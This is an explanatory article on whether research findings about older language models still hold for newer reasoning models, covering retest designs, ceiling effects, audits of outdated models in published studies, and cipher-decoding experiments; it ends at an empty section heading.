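# Whether Findings About Older Language Models Hold for Newer Ones, Including Reasoning Models

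## What changes between model generations, and how a finding can be retested

A large language model is a computer program that produces text, and its behaviour comes from training on enormous amounts of writing. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini all run on such models. Researchers have measured in detail what these models do well and badly, but developers replace them so often that much of this research describes models few people still use. Most of the replacements released since late 2024 also differ from earlier models by writing out their reasoning at length before they answer. Whether an older finding still holds depends on what changed between generations, and finding out requires a well-chosen test.

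### How developers train a language model

Training begins with pretraining, in which the model predicts the next token (a word or a piece of one) in text from web pages, books and code. After each prediction, an algorithm slightly adjusts the model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine its output, to make the correct token more likely. *Towards Large Reasoning Models* (Hao, Xu and colleagues, 2025) traces both a model's command of language and its knowledge of the world to this stage. The model is nearly always a transformer, a network design from 2017 that can use earlier tokens when processing each one.

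A pretrained model continues text, which is different from answering a question, so developers train it further on example requests paired with good answers. This step is called instruction tuning. The model still learns by predicting the next token, but, as Hao and colleagues explain, training now generally adjusts the model only on its predictions of the answer's tokens. Usually, people then rank alternative answers, and further training makes the model more likely to give the kind they prefer. Training for most chat models of 2023 and 2024 ended there. With a request such as "think step by step", users could still get these models to write some intermediate text before the answer, called a chain of thought, which often raised accuracy.

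Reasoning training builds that habit into the model. OpenAI's o1, the first widely used reasoning model, appeared in September 2024, and about four months later the Chinese company DeepSeek published its full training method in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). DeepSeek's researchers took a model that had only been through pretraining and had it write 16 attempts at each question. A program checked the final answers by comparing mathematical results with known ones or running code against prepared tests. The model was rewarded for correct answers and for placing its working between the right markers, but nobody graded the working itself.

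The method, a form of reinforcement learning, scores each attempt against the others in its group:

advantage = (reward of this attempt − mean reward of the group) ÷ standard deviation of the group

If 4 of the 16 attempts are correct, and the reward for markers is ignored, the mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43. A correct attempt then gets an advantage of about +1.73 and a wrong one about −0.58, so training makes correct attempts more likely and wrong ones less likely. If all 16 attempts are correct, or all are wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from that question.

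During training, accuracy on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition for school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. The chains of thought also grew longer, although DeepSeek did not reward length. Both length and accuracy jumped when the researchers doubled the maximum length partway through. This first model mixed English with Chinese and was weak at ordinary writing. For the general-use version, DeepSeek added examples of readable working and rewards based on human preferences, so even in this case "the same model plus reasoning" is a simplification.

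The reward in reasoning training depends on a checker. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists exact answer checkers, compilers, unit tests and proof checkers, which suit mathematics and programming far better than tasks such as consoling someone. This is one reason to expect reasoning training to overturn some older findings but not others.

Besides being trained differently, a reasoning model spends more computation on each question because it generates extra tokens to work through the problem. This is called inference-time reasoning. Later models let the user adjust the amount, and Raschka explains how in *Controlling Reasoning Effort in LLMs*. Qwen3, a model family from the Chinese company Alibaba, has an on/off switch. Switching reasoning off inserts an empty block of working at the start of the reply, and the model goes straight to the answer because it saw many such examples in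 training. Other models have graded levels of reasoning effort. For Inkling, a 2026 model, the developer stated an effort level in each training prompt and penalized every token, more heavily at low effort. Raschka adds that most current language models are effectively reasoning models, so few new releases are of the older kind.

### What a successor inherits

A new model reuses much of the previous one. The Olmo family shows this well because the Allen Institute for AI publishes its data and training code as well as the weights. In *Olmo 3*, Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025) kept the transformer design, the method of dividing text into tokens and most of the numerical settings of OLMo 2. They doubled the length of text the model handles in pretraining and changed part of the attention mechanism. The larger differences are in the later training data, which has more mathematics, code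 and worked reasoning, and in the reinforcement learning at the end.

Between the 32-billion-parameter versions of OLMo 2 Instruct and Olmo 3.1 Think, accuracy rose from 4.6% to 80.6% on AIME 2024 and from 13.3% to 80.1% on a set of logic-grid puzzles, but fell from 37.2% to 30.9% on PopQA, which tests factual recall. A finding about long calculations in OLMo 2 would therefore be a poor guide to its successor, though a finding about gaps in factual recall might still hold.

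Reasoning training after the base stage does not account for all of the gains or all of the loss. The two base models, which had not yet been through instruction tuning or reinforcement learning, already differed in the same directions. The newer one scored 43.8% on a standard mathematics test, against 31.0% for the older one, and 75.3% on *Jeopardy!* trivia, against 79.1%. These earlier differences may still partly reflect training on reasoning, because Ettinger and colleagues included worked chains of thought in the last part of base training.

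### Four claims inside one finding

"The finding no longer holds" can mean several things. In an invented 2023 study, a team gives three chat models 200 questions about train timetables. Model A answers 60% correctly, B 50% and C 45%. When the team shuffles the rows so that trains are no longer listed in order of departure, A's score drops to 45%. The team concludes that the models pick the first row that roughly fits instead of comparing times.

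The 60% is a **score**, the kind of finding that goes out of date fastest. A's successor might score 95%, for example. The order A, B, C is a **ranking**, which can change if C's developer is the first to adopt reasoning training. The finding that shuffling lowers accuracy is the **direction of an effect**. It still holds if the successor's accuracy drops from 95% to 92% on shuffled timetables.

The **explanation** is the hardest of the four to retest, because repeating the original measurement may not test it. If models pick the first row that fits, their wrong answers should mostly be early rows. The successor's wrong answers might instead be scattered over the timetable, perhaps because it miscopies a time in a long chain of thought. Shuffling the rows would then still lower accuracy, but for a different reason. A model may also still favour early rows but correct for this in its chain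 of thought, so that the effect disappears while its cause remains.

### Three designs for studying change

The most direct design runs the same test on an older model and a newer one. It shows whether today's model still has the problem, but the result reflects the combined effect of everything that changed. Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, points out that reasoning and non-reasoning models differ at once in training data, later training, tokenizer and size, so a gap between them cannot be attributed to reasoning in particular.

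Even comparing a reasoning model with the chat model from the same release may not isolate the effect of reasoning training. Olmo 3 comes in Think and Instruct versions, but *Mind the (DH) Gap!* (2026) notes that instruction tuning of the smaller Instruct model started from the Think model's weights, so the "non-reasoning" model had already learned from long chains of thought.

In a **same-weights comparison**, the researcher tests one model with its reasoning switched on and then off. Althoubi did this with two sizes of Qwen3, keeping the prompt, sampling settings and grading fixed, so any difference between the two conditions comes from inference-time reasoning. If a weakness appears in both, writing a chain of thought does not fix it. *Trust, but Don't Verify* (2026) found that four models with switchable reasoning did not treat sources with impossible statistics differently from sources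 with valid ones, whether reasoning was on or off.

Comparing the same model with reasoning on and off does not measure the effect of reasoning *training*, because the model went through that training in both conditions. *Thinking Sparks!* (2025) also reports that Qwen3 with reasoning off relies on a broader and more redundant set of attention heads, the components that carry information between tokens. Qwen3 in this mode is therefore a poor substitute for a 2023 chat model.

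Turning reasoning on and off to compare results is not always possible in practice. Althoubi describes an earlier researcher's attempt through a hosted service that accepted the setting but ignored it, returning identical output either way. Madur (2026), in *How Does Thinking Mode Change LLM Moral Judgments?*, compared five models and found that light reasoning averaged 33 tokens per reply for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 2,639 for Qwen3.5. Reasoning changed the verdict in 1% of scenarios for Claude and 9% for Qwen. Claude's judgments may be steadier, but 33 tokens is too little reasoning to test this well. For one Google model, Madur could only compare minimal reasoning with low. According to OpenAI's developer guide, GPT-6.2 Astra rejects requests to set reasoning effort to "none", so the on/off test cannot be run on that model.

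**A sweep of reasoning effort.** The third option is to keep one model and vary how much it reasons. If shuffling lowers the timetable model's score by 12 points at low effort, 7 at medium and 3 at high, that is better evidence that reasoning plays a role than a single on/off difference. A sweep can also reveal an effect that reverses once the reasoning passes a certain length. Like the switch, though, it doesn't measure what training contributes.

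How researchers vary the amount of reasoning matters because some methods change other things too. *Entertain, then Cancel* (2026), a study of how models interpret "some" and "or", distinguishes caps on the number of reasoning tokens from named effort levels. A cap changes only the amount of reasoning, while an effort level, in the openly released models the study used, also changes the system prompt, the standing instructions placed before the question. The study therefore uses the caps to support its claims that more reasoning produces a larger effect. Because caps cut chains of thought off midway, the study also sorted uncapped answers to the same question by length.

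Running two models at their default settings is also a choice, because the defaults can differ. Microsoft's *ReasoningEffort type* page lists medium effort as the default for OpenAI's reasoning models before GPT-5.1, and no reasoning as the default for GPT-5.1. A retest that used the defaults for GPT-5.1 and an earlier reasoning model would compare a model that does not reason with one that does, and readers could not tell unless the study reported its settings.

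### A result on emotional support, withdrawn

Huang, Liu and colleagues (2026) encountered the difference between the first two designs in *Does Capability Transfer to Subjective Behavior — and Would Our Instruments Tell Us?* They had language models hold short conversations with a simulated person in distress, and another model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, scored the replies from 1 to 10 on several qualities. One was restraint in giving advice, which meant listening when the person wanted to be heard.

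Three reasoning models did badly on it. OpenAI's o3 scored 2.21 points below GPT-5.4, DeepSeek-R1 scored 1.92 below DeepSeek-V3.2, and GLM-Z1-9B scored 2.74 below GLM-4-9B. An earlier version of the paper concluded that reasoning degrades restraint. A plausible explanation was that a model's reasoning leads it to offer solutions.

Huang and colleagues then switched reasoning on and off within 11 models, using up to 27 matched scenarios for each. None showed a statistically significant fall, and three showed a significant rise. The average change was +0.17 points, with a 95% interval from −0.17 to +0.57. They withdrew the claim. The gaps between the original pairs were real, but each pair compared two different models, so the gaps could have come from differences other than reasoning.

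Much of the result depended on which chat model each reasoning model was compared with. o1 scored 0.85 points better, on average across all nine qualities, than GPT-4 Turbo, a chat model from the same period. The later reasoning models looked worse when compared with chat models from 2026, which had improved in the meantime. Two of those chat models, GPT-5.4 and DeepSeek-V3.2, also have a reasoning mode and appear again among the 11 on/off tests.

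The retraction concerns only the effect of switching reasoning on. An average drop of two points from doing so is now very hard to believe, at least by this one judge's scores. Reasoning training could still have lowered restraint in both modes, which an on/off test would not detect.

### Ceilings, and why the old model needs a second test

Strong new models can also produce a ceiling effect, where scores are so close to 100% that they hide a remaining weakness. In the timetable example, shuffling lowered model A's score by 15 points and its successor's by only 3, which looks like a fivefold improvement. But wrong answers rose by 38% for A, from 40 to 55 per hundred, and by 60% for the successor, from 5 to 8. Whether the successor is less sensitive to shuffling depends on the measure, and testing both models on harder timetables would be the way to find out.

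Althoubi met this with real data. Sampling eight answers to a mathematics problem and keeping the most common one raised accuracy by 3.5 percentage points in non-reasoning models and by 1.1 in reasoning models. It looked as if the technique had lost two-thirds of its value. But the reasoning models started at around 95%, with far less left to gain. As a share of the available room,

(accuracy with eight samples − accuracy with one) ÷ (1 − accuracy with one),

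the two gains were 0.249 and 0.250. Althoubi withdrew the threefold difference as a result. The real ceiling can also sit below 100%, because tests contain mistakes. If 3% of the official answers are wrong, a model that gets everything right will score about 97%.

Mistakes in a test are also the reason to run the old model again. Suppose someone retesting the timetable study finds ambiguous questions, repairs them and gets 95% from A's successor. The rise from 60% could come from the better model or from the repairs, so A needs to be run on the repaired test too. If A scores 60% again, the rise came from the better model. If it scores 90%, the ambiguous questions caused most of its original errors.

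A small or mismatched baseline can mislead in the same way. Huang and colleagues first reported that advice restraint fell by 0.63 points from Claude Opus 4.6 to Opus 4.7, but the apparent decline came from the comparison, which relied on only four shared scenarios. When they ran both models again on the same 30 scenarios, restraint rose by 0.30 points, with an interval that included zero.

Such a check is possible only while the old model is available. When the same team tried to extend its comparisons to older models, its requests for Claude 3.5 Haiku and for Gemini 1.5 and 2.0 returned errors on the services it used. Models with downloadable weights can still be tested as long as somebody has kept a copy.

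## How old the models in published studies are, and how they were set up

Most published studies don't cover current models, which makes retesting more important, and many leave out settings that a retest would need. Gringras and Salahshoor (2026) measured both problems in *Frontier Lag*. They searched OpenAlex, an open index of academic work, for terms such as "ChatGPT" and "large language model", and found 112,303 papers dated from January 2022 to the start of April 2026. They kept the 18,574 that tested a named model on an applied task and reported a numerical result. Most of these are in medicine or in a catch-all category, and the rest are in law, coding, education and scientific reasoning. A language model sorted the papers and extracted the details, and two people independently labelled a sample to check its work.

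### Distance from the best available model

Release dates are a crude guide to how outdated a model is, because developers often release a strong and a weak model on the same day. Gringras and Salahshoor therefore used the Epoch Capabilities Index, a single score for general ability that the research group Epoch AI calculates from 41 standard tests (benchmarks). A typical model has results on only some of them, so Epoch AI uses a method from educational testing for comparing students who sat different exams. The method uses models with results on several tests to estimate how hard each test is, and it gives models higher scores for doing well on harder tests. Epoch AI sets the scale by fixing Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150.

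A three-point difference on this scale can be noticeable. In Epoch AI's *Interpreting ECI*, GPT-5 mini at medium effort has an index of 142.0 and solved 19% of FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, while GPT-5 nano at high effort has 138.8 and solved 8%. However, *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* compares the units to IQ points, whose spacing comes from modelling assumptions, so a ten-point gain low on the scale may not be the same improvement as a ten-point gain high on it.

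For each paper, the audit calculated:

gap = index of the best model available on the evaluation date − index of the best model the paper tested

The median gap was 10.45 points across the 12,668 papers for which it could be calculated. That is about a third larger than the 7.9-point difference between Claude 3.7 Sonnet (142.0) and Claude Opus 4.5 (149.9), and a little smaller than the average difference of about 12 points between successive major generations in a model family. About one paper in six tested the best model available.

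The gap grew by 4.07 points per year of publication, but not steadily. The median gap was 12.63 points for papers from 2023, equal to the difference between GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4. It fell to 2.21 in 2024, when GPT-4 became the most common choice, and rose to 14.01 for papers from 2025 onward. Much stronger models existed by then, but the best model in a paper was still most often GPT-4o or GPT-4.

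### What the missing dates do to the headline figure

The gap depends on when the testing took place, but only 18.4% of the papers whose full text the audit could process gave a date. For the others, Gringras and Salahshoor assumed that testing took place 180 days before publication, or on the model's release date if that was later. An earlier assumed date makes the gap smaller, because fewer strong models existed by then.

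| How the audit dates the tests or reads "ChatGPT" | Median gap |
|---|---|
| Undated tests took place on the publication date | 14.84 |
| Undated tests took place 180 days earlier (main analysis) | 10.45 |
| Undated tests took place 365 days earlier | 3.83 |
| Only the 746 papers that state a date | 3.52 |
| 180 days, leaving out papers that mention "ChatGPT" without a version | 7.49 |
| 180 days, reading "ChatGPT" as the best OpenAI model it then offered | 2.21 |

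Only the 746 papers with stated dates and index scores need no guess about timing. Their median gap is about a third of the headline figure, and at least a quarter of them had no gap. The assumed 180 days may be too short, since assuming a full year gives nearly the same result as these papers. But the papers may also be unusual. Medical papers gave a date far more often than coding papers (28% against 5%), and the full texts available to the audit came disproportionately from 2023 and 2024, the latter being the year with the small gap. Researchers who record their dates might also choose their models more carefully. Applying the 180-day assumption to the same 746 papers would help to separate these explanations.

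The phrase "almost a generation behind" rests on an assumption, and the evidence on dates is consistent with a typical gap anywhere from about 3.5 to 15 points. A median gap above zero is not very informative, as Gringras and Salahshoor acknowledge, because a paper can hardly test a model better than the best one available. The growth in the gap is more informative. It stayed positive under every assumed delay, ranging from 1.83 to 6.03 points a year.

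The same assumption complicates the comparison between journals (a median gap of 12.63) and the preprint server arXiv (2.91). Preprints usually appear sooner after the experiments than journal articles do, so assuming a 180-day delay for both probably makes preprints look more up to date than they are and journal articles look less up to date than they are.

A second audit avoids the problem by counting how many months old the newest model named in each study was when the study came out. *The widening evaluation gap in medical large language model research* (Bin Tareaf, Al-Rajab and Loucif, 2026) found that the average gap in medical papers rose from about four months in early 2023 to eighteen in the second quarter of 2026. This gap includes time spent in peer review, so the audit measures something slightly different, but its result is consistent with the first audit's.

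Randomised trials are usually the most trusted kind of medical evidence, but 62% of those that named a model tested a family that its developer had stopped updating, compared with 16% of preprints. Bin Tareaf and colleagues attribute this more to the choice of model than to the slowness of trials, because trials of families still in development were no further behind than other studies. That comparison includes only 22 trials and can't fully separate the two causes, since a trial that starts with a current model may end up in the discontinued group because it took three years.

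### Age, tier and settings

Gringras and Salahshoor divide the problem into three parts without adding them together. The first is age, meaning that better models had come out by the time of the test.

The second is the choice of a weaker model when a stronger one from the same family was available, such as GPT-4o mini instead of GPT-4o. The audit counts a model as a stronger sibling if it belongs to the same family, has a higher capability index and came out within 90 days of the tested model. In the 4,014 papers with such a sibling, the median difference was 12.63 points. The difference had to be positive because only stronger siblings count. The median is also sensitive to the release dates and the index used. In 2,588 of the papers, the pair is GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4, with release dates exactly 90 days apart. OpenAI's own date for GPT-4 puts them 91 days apart, just outside the limit,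 and using it lowers the median to 8.54. On another capability index, from the company Artificial Analysis, the median is zero.

The evidence on the third part, unreported settings, is much firmer because it needs no capability scale. Among papers that tested a model capable of reasoning, 2.2% of abstracts (23 of 1,044) and 21.2% of full texts (111 of 524) stated whether reasoning was on. Most full texts (71.9%) described their prompting, but only 5.6% of those testing models that could use tools stated whether the model had any. Just 36 of 3,052 papers reported every setting that applied to them. Readers of most papers on reasoning models therefore cannot tell whether a result was obtained with reasoning on or off.

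### Conclusions about "AI"

After correcting for labelling errors, Gringras and Salahshoor estimate that 52.5% of abstracts (95% interval 47.3% to 57.9%) state their conclusion about "AI" or language models in general rather than about the models tested. The odds of such a claim rose by about 23% with each year of publication. Some of these claims may be reasonable, since the audit does not distinguish a conclusion based on a dozen strong models from one based on a single weak one.

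In the fields where a human comparison was expected in the audit, 8.9% of papers had all three problems: a gap of at least 12 points, weak or unreported settings, and a general claim about AI without any human comparison.

Gringras and Salahshoor say explicitly that none of this shows a paper's result is wrong. They reran no experiments, and a weakness found in GPT-4 may well persist in its successors. They also checked whether papers with negative conclusions had tested weaker models relative to the best available, as one might expect if outdated models caused many reported failures. They found no clear difference (−0.29 points, with an interval from −0.79 to +0.20).

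### How a setting can produce a finding

The audit's example of how much settings matter is weak. Nine downgrades lower Claude Opus 4.6's score on a software-repair benchmark from 80.8% to 9.9%, but six of the steps are estimates and the three measured ones also switch to an older model. Simpson, Kozak and Doake (2026) provide better examples in *Confidently Wrong*, partly by correcting their own mistakes.

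Simpson and colleagues study rules with nested exceptions. In one invented law, spacecraft crew need 500 flight hours and a pilot's licence, unless they are at least 60. Orbital missions cancel the age exemption, but anyone with 1,000 hours is exempt regardless. A 25-year-old with 1,500 hours and no licence therefore meets the flight requirement, yet Claude Opus 4.6 approved such an applicant in only one of three runs. Simpson and colleagues work at Aethis, a company developing a rule engine that the paper presents as the more reliable option. Their background section relies on older failures, including planning results from 2022 and a 2024 study of irrelevant clauses in school arithmetic.

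Early versions of the paper reported that GPT-5.4 got 10 of 11 insurance cases right at its default reasoning effort and 7 of 11 at low effort. This suggested that less reasoning made the model worse at handling exceptions, though a difference of three cases out of 11 was weak evidence. When the team reran the cases, explicitly requesting low effort and logging every call, GPT-5.4 got all 11 right. They also found that their comparison script could not set low effort, and that no other saved script had produced the score of 7. They withdrew the claim. Their best guess is that a fault in the test software caused the lower score, although the model could have changed between the runs.

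GPT-5.3 had earlier scored 3 of 11 on these cases because the test software cut off some replies before the answer appeared and then marked them wrong. Fixing this raised its score to 7, so the software had caused half of its apparent failures.

Prompts can have an even larger effect. In one task, GPT-5.4 had to decide whether a contract clause contained a promise not to sue. It scored 53.9% with the benchmark's standard prompt, which includes worked examples, because it answered "yes" to almost everything. Without the examples, it scored 92.9% on the same 154 clauses. A study that used only the standard prompt could have accurately reported that GPT-5.4 did little better than guessing, yet misled readers about what the model can do.

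The names of settings can be misleading. On 20 harder insurance cases, GPT-5.4 reasoned about every case at "low" effort but did no extended reasoning at its default effort.

### What a checklist would fix

Gringras and Salahshoor propose a 13-item reporting checklist called VERSIO-AI. It covers the exact model version, testing dates, choice of tier, reasoning and effort settings, tools, prompts, number of runs, and whether the conclusions match the evidence. They propose that journals reject without review any paper that omits the exact version, whether reasoning was on, or what the result is meant to represent (such as the best AI available or a cheaper model in everyday use). They estimate that reporting all three takes about two sentences.

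The main argument for reporting this information is that it takes very little effort to write down and is often impossible to recover later. Existing guidelines cover clinical trials and medical prediction models, but not the most common kind of study, in which researchers give an existing model a set of questions. Enforcement is also inconsistent. Half of the randomised trials that Bin Tareaf and colleagues examined did not identify the model version, although the guidelines for such trials require it.

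The testing date arguably belongs among the essential items too. The audit's main finding depends on dates that most papers leave out, and a version name may not be enough to replace them. Simpson and colleagues saw Claude Opus 4.6 rise from 89.7% to 98.5% on the spacecraft cases between March and April 2026, under the same name and with the same prompt. Gringras and Salahshoor have not settled whether the date is essential. The separate specification for VERSIO-AI makes version and date the grounds for rejection.

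The paper with the withdrawn result stated its setting, "low reasoning effort", but nobody could show that the software had applied it. A checklist would not have caught this, because checking whether a setting was applied requires saved code and a log of each call.

### Rankings and shared failures

Better reporting makes an old result easier to interpret, but some results remain more useful than others once the models are obsolete. Reiter (2026), in *Comparing performance of LLMs is not very interesting*, argues that there is little reason to care whether one obsolete model beat another. The best score in a group of models is more useful because it indicates how close the task is to being solved. A failure that every model in the group shares is the most useful result, since it may reflect a limitation of the technology.

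Reiter's example is a trial in which members of the public used GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+ to work out what was wrong in a medical scenario. GPT-4o's users did better than Command R+'s, which is little evidence about the models' successors. All three groups did worse than people who used ordinary methods such as a web search. All three models did much better when the researchers gave them the scenario directly, so the difficulty lay more in the exchange between person and model than in medical knowledge. Reiter expects findings like this to last longer than the ranking of the models, but insists that any claim about newer models needs new data.

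*Can LLMs Help Uncover Insights about LLMs?* (Park, Kang and colleagues, 2025) uses a language model to collect results from many papers into one dataset, which is one way to look for such patterns on a large scale. But this method can't recover settings that the papers never reported.

Agreement between models is also weaker evidence when the models are similar. The three in Reiter's example were all chat models from before reasoning training became standard, so a weakness they share could belong to that generation. Shared settings can also make a failure look common to models from different developers. In one of the 20 harder insurance cases, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.4 at its default effort all approved a claim that the policy excludes, but GPT-5.4 correctly rejected it at low effort, where it did reason.

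## Decoding ciphers and reversing lists: sensitivity to likely answers

A failure that several models share is better evidence about their successors when a shared trait explains it. In *Embers of Autoregression* (2023), R. Thomas McCoy and four colleagues proposed such an explanation. They argued that training on next-word prediction (autoregression) affects a model's performance even on tasks unrelated to prediction. A model should do better when the correct answer is likely text, and better on a common task than on an equally simple rare one. The first version tested GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on eleven tasks. The journal version, *Embers of autoregression show how large language models are shaped* (McCoy, Yao and colleagues, 2024), also covers Claude 3, Llama 3 and Gemini 1.0.

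### Why likelihood should matter

Most of the tasks have exactly one correct answer, which a simple procedure will find. Decoding a cipher is one example, and writing a list of words in reverse order is another. The argument that likelihood still matters starts from Bayes' rule. A text predictor looks for the output with the highest probability given the input, which is the output that maximizes

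P(input | output) × P(output)

P(output) is how likely the output text is before considering the input. P(input | output) is how likely the input would be if that output were correct. For a cipher, P(input | output) should be zero for every candidate except the right one, so P(output) should make no difference. But a neural network's estimates are rarely that exact. Its estimate of P(input | output) is slightly above zero for some wrong candidates, so P(output) can affect which candidate it chooses.

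In one test, the correct decoding was that people's names "were chanted for security reasons", but GPT-4 wrote "changed" instead of "chanted". Suppose, with invented numbers, that GPT-4 assigned a P(input | output) of 0.9 to the "chanted" sentence and 0.05 to the "changed" one, but that the "changed" sentence was 50 times as likely in ordinary text. Multiplying each P(input | output) by the sentence's relative likelihood would give 0.9 for "chanted" and 2.5 for "changed", so GPT-4 would favor the wrong sentence.

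This sensitivity should be greater on rare tasks, because a model that has seen few examples has noisier estimates of P(input | output). In one case, GPT-4 decoded a message in a rare cipher as Hamlet's "To be or not to be" speech, when the real message was about a doctor of humanities who had founded a newspaper.

### The same message in two ciphers

A shift cipher moves every letter a fixed number of places forward in the alphabet, starting again at A after Z. Here is "Stay here" with two different shifts:

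| Message | S | t | a | y | h | e | r | e |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Place in the alphabet | 19 | 20 | 1 | 25 | 8 | 5 | 18 | 5 |
| Shifted by 13 | F | g | n | l | u | r | e | r |
| Shifted by 12 | E | f | m | k | t | q | d | q |

Decoding "Fgnl urer" means subtracting 13 from each letter's position in the alphabet and adding 26 if the result is below 1. F is the 6th letter, so it becomes 6 − 13 + 26 = 19, which is S. Decoding "Efmk tqdq" follows the same procedure with 12 instead of 13. E is the 5th letter, so it becomes 5 − 12 + 26 = 19, also S.

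A shift of 13 is over 100 times more common in web text than a shift of 12. Members of puzzle forums use it to hide hints from people who don't want them. Shifts of 1 and 3 are also fairly common, 1 because it is the simplest example and 3 because Julius Caesar used it. GPT-4 decoded at least half of the messages correctly with each of the shifts 1, 3 and 13, and under 3% with any of the other 22. A shift of 13 has the advantage that shifting in the wrong direction still gives the right answer, but that isn't true of 1 or 3, so it can't explain the pattern.

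McCoy and colleagues used an older model, GPT-2, to estimate how probable each answer was as a piece of text. "Are they now building a bridge of their own?" is likely, and "Are their jungle of dogs a yet climbing own?" is unlikely. When decoding a cipher with a shift of 13, GPT-4 got 51% of the likely sentences right and 13% of the unlikely ones. When reversing lists of words, it got 97% right if the answer was likely and 53% if it was unlikely. The likelihood of the input usually affected accuracy much less.

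The researchers claimed only that some cases are harder than others for these models, not that the models couldn't do them. They asked for answers without a chain of thought because their comparison only required treating both conditions the same way. A retest therefore has to measure the gap in performance between likely and unlikely answers.

### The retest on o1-preview

The same team tested o1-preview, the first version of OpenAI's o1, soon after its release. *When a language model is optimized for reasoning* (McCoy, Yao and colleagues, 2024) used the model's default settings and left out the tasks with the most examples because of the cost.

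o1-preview did better on likely answers than on unlikely ones in all four tasks: decoding shift ciphers, decoding Pig Latin (a children's code in which "frogs" becomes "ogsfray"), reversing lists, and swapping each "a" or "the" with the word before it. On shift ciphers, its accuracy ranged from 47% for the least likely answers to 92% for the most likely, so its worst result was almost as good as GPT-4's best. The effect was in the same direction as for GPT-4, but whether it was smaller depends on the measure. The gap between best and worst accuracy grew from 38 percentage points for GPT-4 to 45 for o1-preview, while the ratio fell from about four to about two.

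The gap between common and rare tasks nearly disappeared. Five pairs of tasks tested it:

- decoding a shift of 13, or a shift of 12
- encoding Pig Latin, or an invented version that adds "-uv" instead of "-ay"
- forming acronyms from the first letters of words, or from the second letters
- calculating (9/5)x + 32, which converts Celsius to Fahrenheit, or (7/5)x + 31
- sorting words into alphabetical order, or into reverse order

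Earlier models had done far better on the common version of at least some of the five pairs. o1-preview scored about the same on both versions of every pair, but many of its scores were close to 100%, so this could have been a ceiling effect.

McCoy and colleagues therefore made two of the tasks harder. In the original sorting lists, the first letter of each word was usually enough to determine the order. In the new lists, every word began with "i", so the model had to compare at least the second letters. It now did substantially better at alphabetical order than at reverse order. For the ciphers, they used less likely messages. Accuracy was similar for shifts of 13 and 12 on the most likely messages, but higher for 13 on less likely ones.

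They also counted thinking tokens, which a reasoning model writes in its chain of thought. OpenAI hid o1-preview's chains of thought but reported their length. On acronyms, the model scored 100% for first letters and 99.9% for second letters, but used far more tokens for second letters. Decoding a shift of 12 also took many more tokens than decoding a shift of 13. The other three pairs showed almost no difference, so the token counts support the effect in two of the five pairs.

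### What a token count measures

A longer chain of thought does not necessarily mean a harder problem. *SCoRE* (2025), a test of commonsense reasoning, found that models wrote more tokens on harder questions, and that the link was stronger in reasoning models than in general ones. But *Performative Thinking?* (2025) found that the length of the chain of thought appeared to follow a maze's complexity on mazes similar to those in training, and not on other types. The paper concludes that length reflects how far a problem is from the training data. *Position* (2025) argues the same, and cites work on both sides of a related dispute about whether token counts match human mental effort.

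This criticism barely weakens the acronym result. McCoy and colleagues wanted to know whether a task's rarity in the training data affects the model, and a measure that follows distance from the training data suits that purpose well. But the result doesn't show that second-letter acronyms need more computation in principle. Nor do the extra tokens that models use on planning problems with obfuscated names show that those problems need more computation in principle.

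### Why the effect might survive reasoning training

McCoy and colleagues suggest two possible causes. One is that a chain of thought is itself generated text, so each step may drift towards likely words. Some evidence for this already existed from models that had only been prompted to reason. In 2024, Prabhakar, Griffiths and McCoy studied such models on shift ciphers and, according to The Decoder, found that probability, memorization and "noisy" reasoning influenced accuracy. The other possible cause is that a reasoning model considers several lines of working and favours the one whose answer looks most plausible.

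Nobody outside OpenAI could check o1-preview's hidden chains of thought for either cause, but other models' chains are visible. Musawi and Lu (2025), in *Towards Contamination Resistant Benchmarks*, asked QwQ-32B, a reasoning model from Alibaba, to decode messages made of nonsense words. It frequently questioned its answer because the result was not English, and it ran out of tokens before settling on one. DeepSeek-R1 raised the same doubt about the one message they gave it, but eventually decoded it correctly. Both cases fit a preference for plausible answers, but the evidence is weak because QwQ-32B's score of zero was partly due to the token limit and DeepSeek-R1 was tested on only one message. Checking whether a decoded message makes sense is also reasonable when most messages do.

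Neither cause explains why the gap between common and rare tasks shrank so much. Reasoning training is the obvious explanation, but o1-preview and GPT-4 are different models, and a difference in size may also have contributed. *Why Larger Models Learn More* (2026) added artificial tasks to pretraining data at controlled frequencies and found that larger models learned rare tasks that smaller ones did not. Claude 3, which had no reasoning training of this kind, already decoded some of the rare shifts well.

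McCoy and colleagues point out that a model that can run code could avoid much of the problem. Musawi and Lu asked GPT-4o to write a program along with its answer, and every program worked when they ran it. But the answers GPT-4o wrote next to the programs, without running them, were no better than with other prompts.

### Later models

Nobody appears to have published a full rerun of these tasks on models from 2025 or 2026. The closest is *Strategy-Induct* (Chen, Huang and Chen, 2026), which studied automatically written prompts and included a test of decoding seven-letter words with all 25 shifts. With a basic step-by-step prompt, GPT-4o scored 79.5%. OpenAI's o3-mini, a reasoning model from January 2025, scored 93.6% at low effort, 97.4% at medium and 98.4% at high.

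The study doesn't give accuracy for each shift, but the overall accuracy limits how large the gap between common and less common shifts can be. Each shift had 25 words. Even if o3-mini at high effort made all its mistakes on the 22 less common shifts, it would have averaged 98.2% on them, less than two points below a perfect score on the common ones. GPT-4's gap was at least 47 points, although it was decoding whole sentences without a chain of thought.

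However, Chen and colleagues used only words to which GPT-2 assigned a high probability, and o1-preview had shown no gap under those conditions either. Whether newer models still do worse on unlikely answers therefore remains untested. The prompt also mattered more than the level of effort. When another prompt told o3-mini to choose a strategy first, its score at high effort fell from 98.4% to 24.6%, which the researchers attribute to answers in the wrong format.

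Two other cipher studies are suggestive. In *Benchmarking Large Language Models for Cryptanalysis and Side-Channel Vulnerabilities* (2025), GPT-4o did poorly on Atbash, a simple but uncommon cipher that reverses the alphabet. *CipherBank* (2025) tested models including o1 and DeepSeek-R1, and found that all of them often got names wrong in two of the ciphers. Names are hard to guess from context, so a bias towards likely text could produce these errors. Ordinary slips could also produce them, because a model can correct a slip more easily in a familiar word than in a name.

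### Nested sentences

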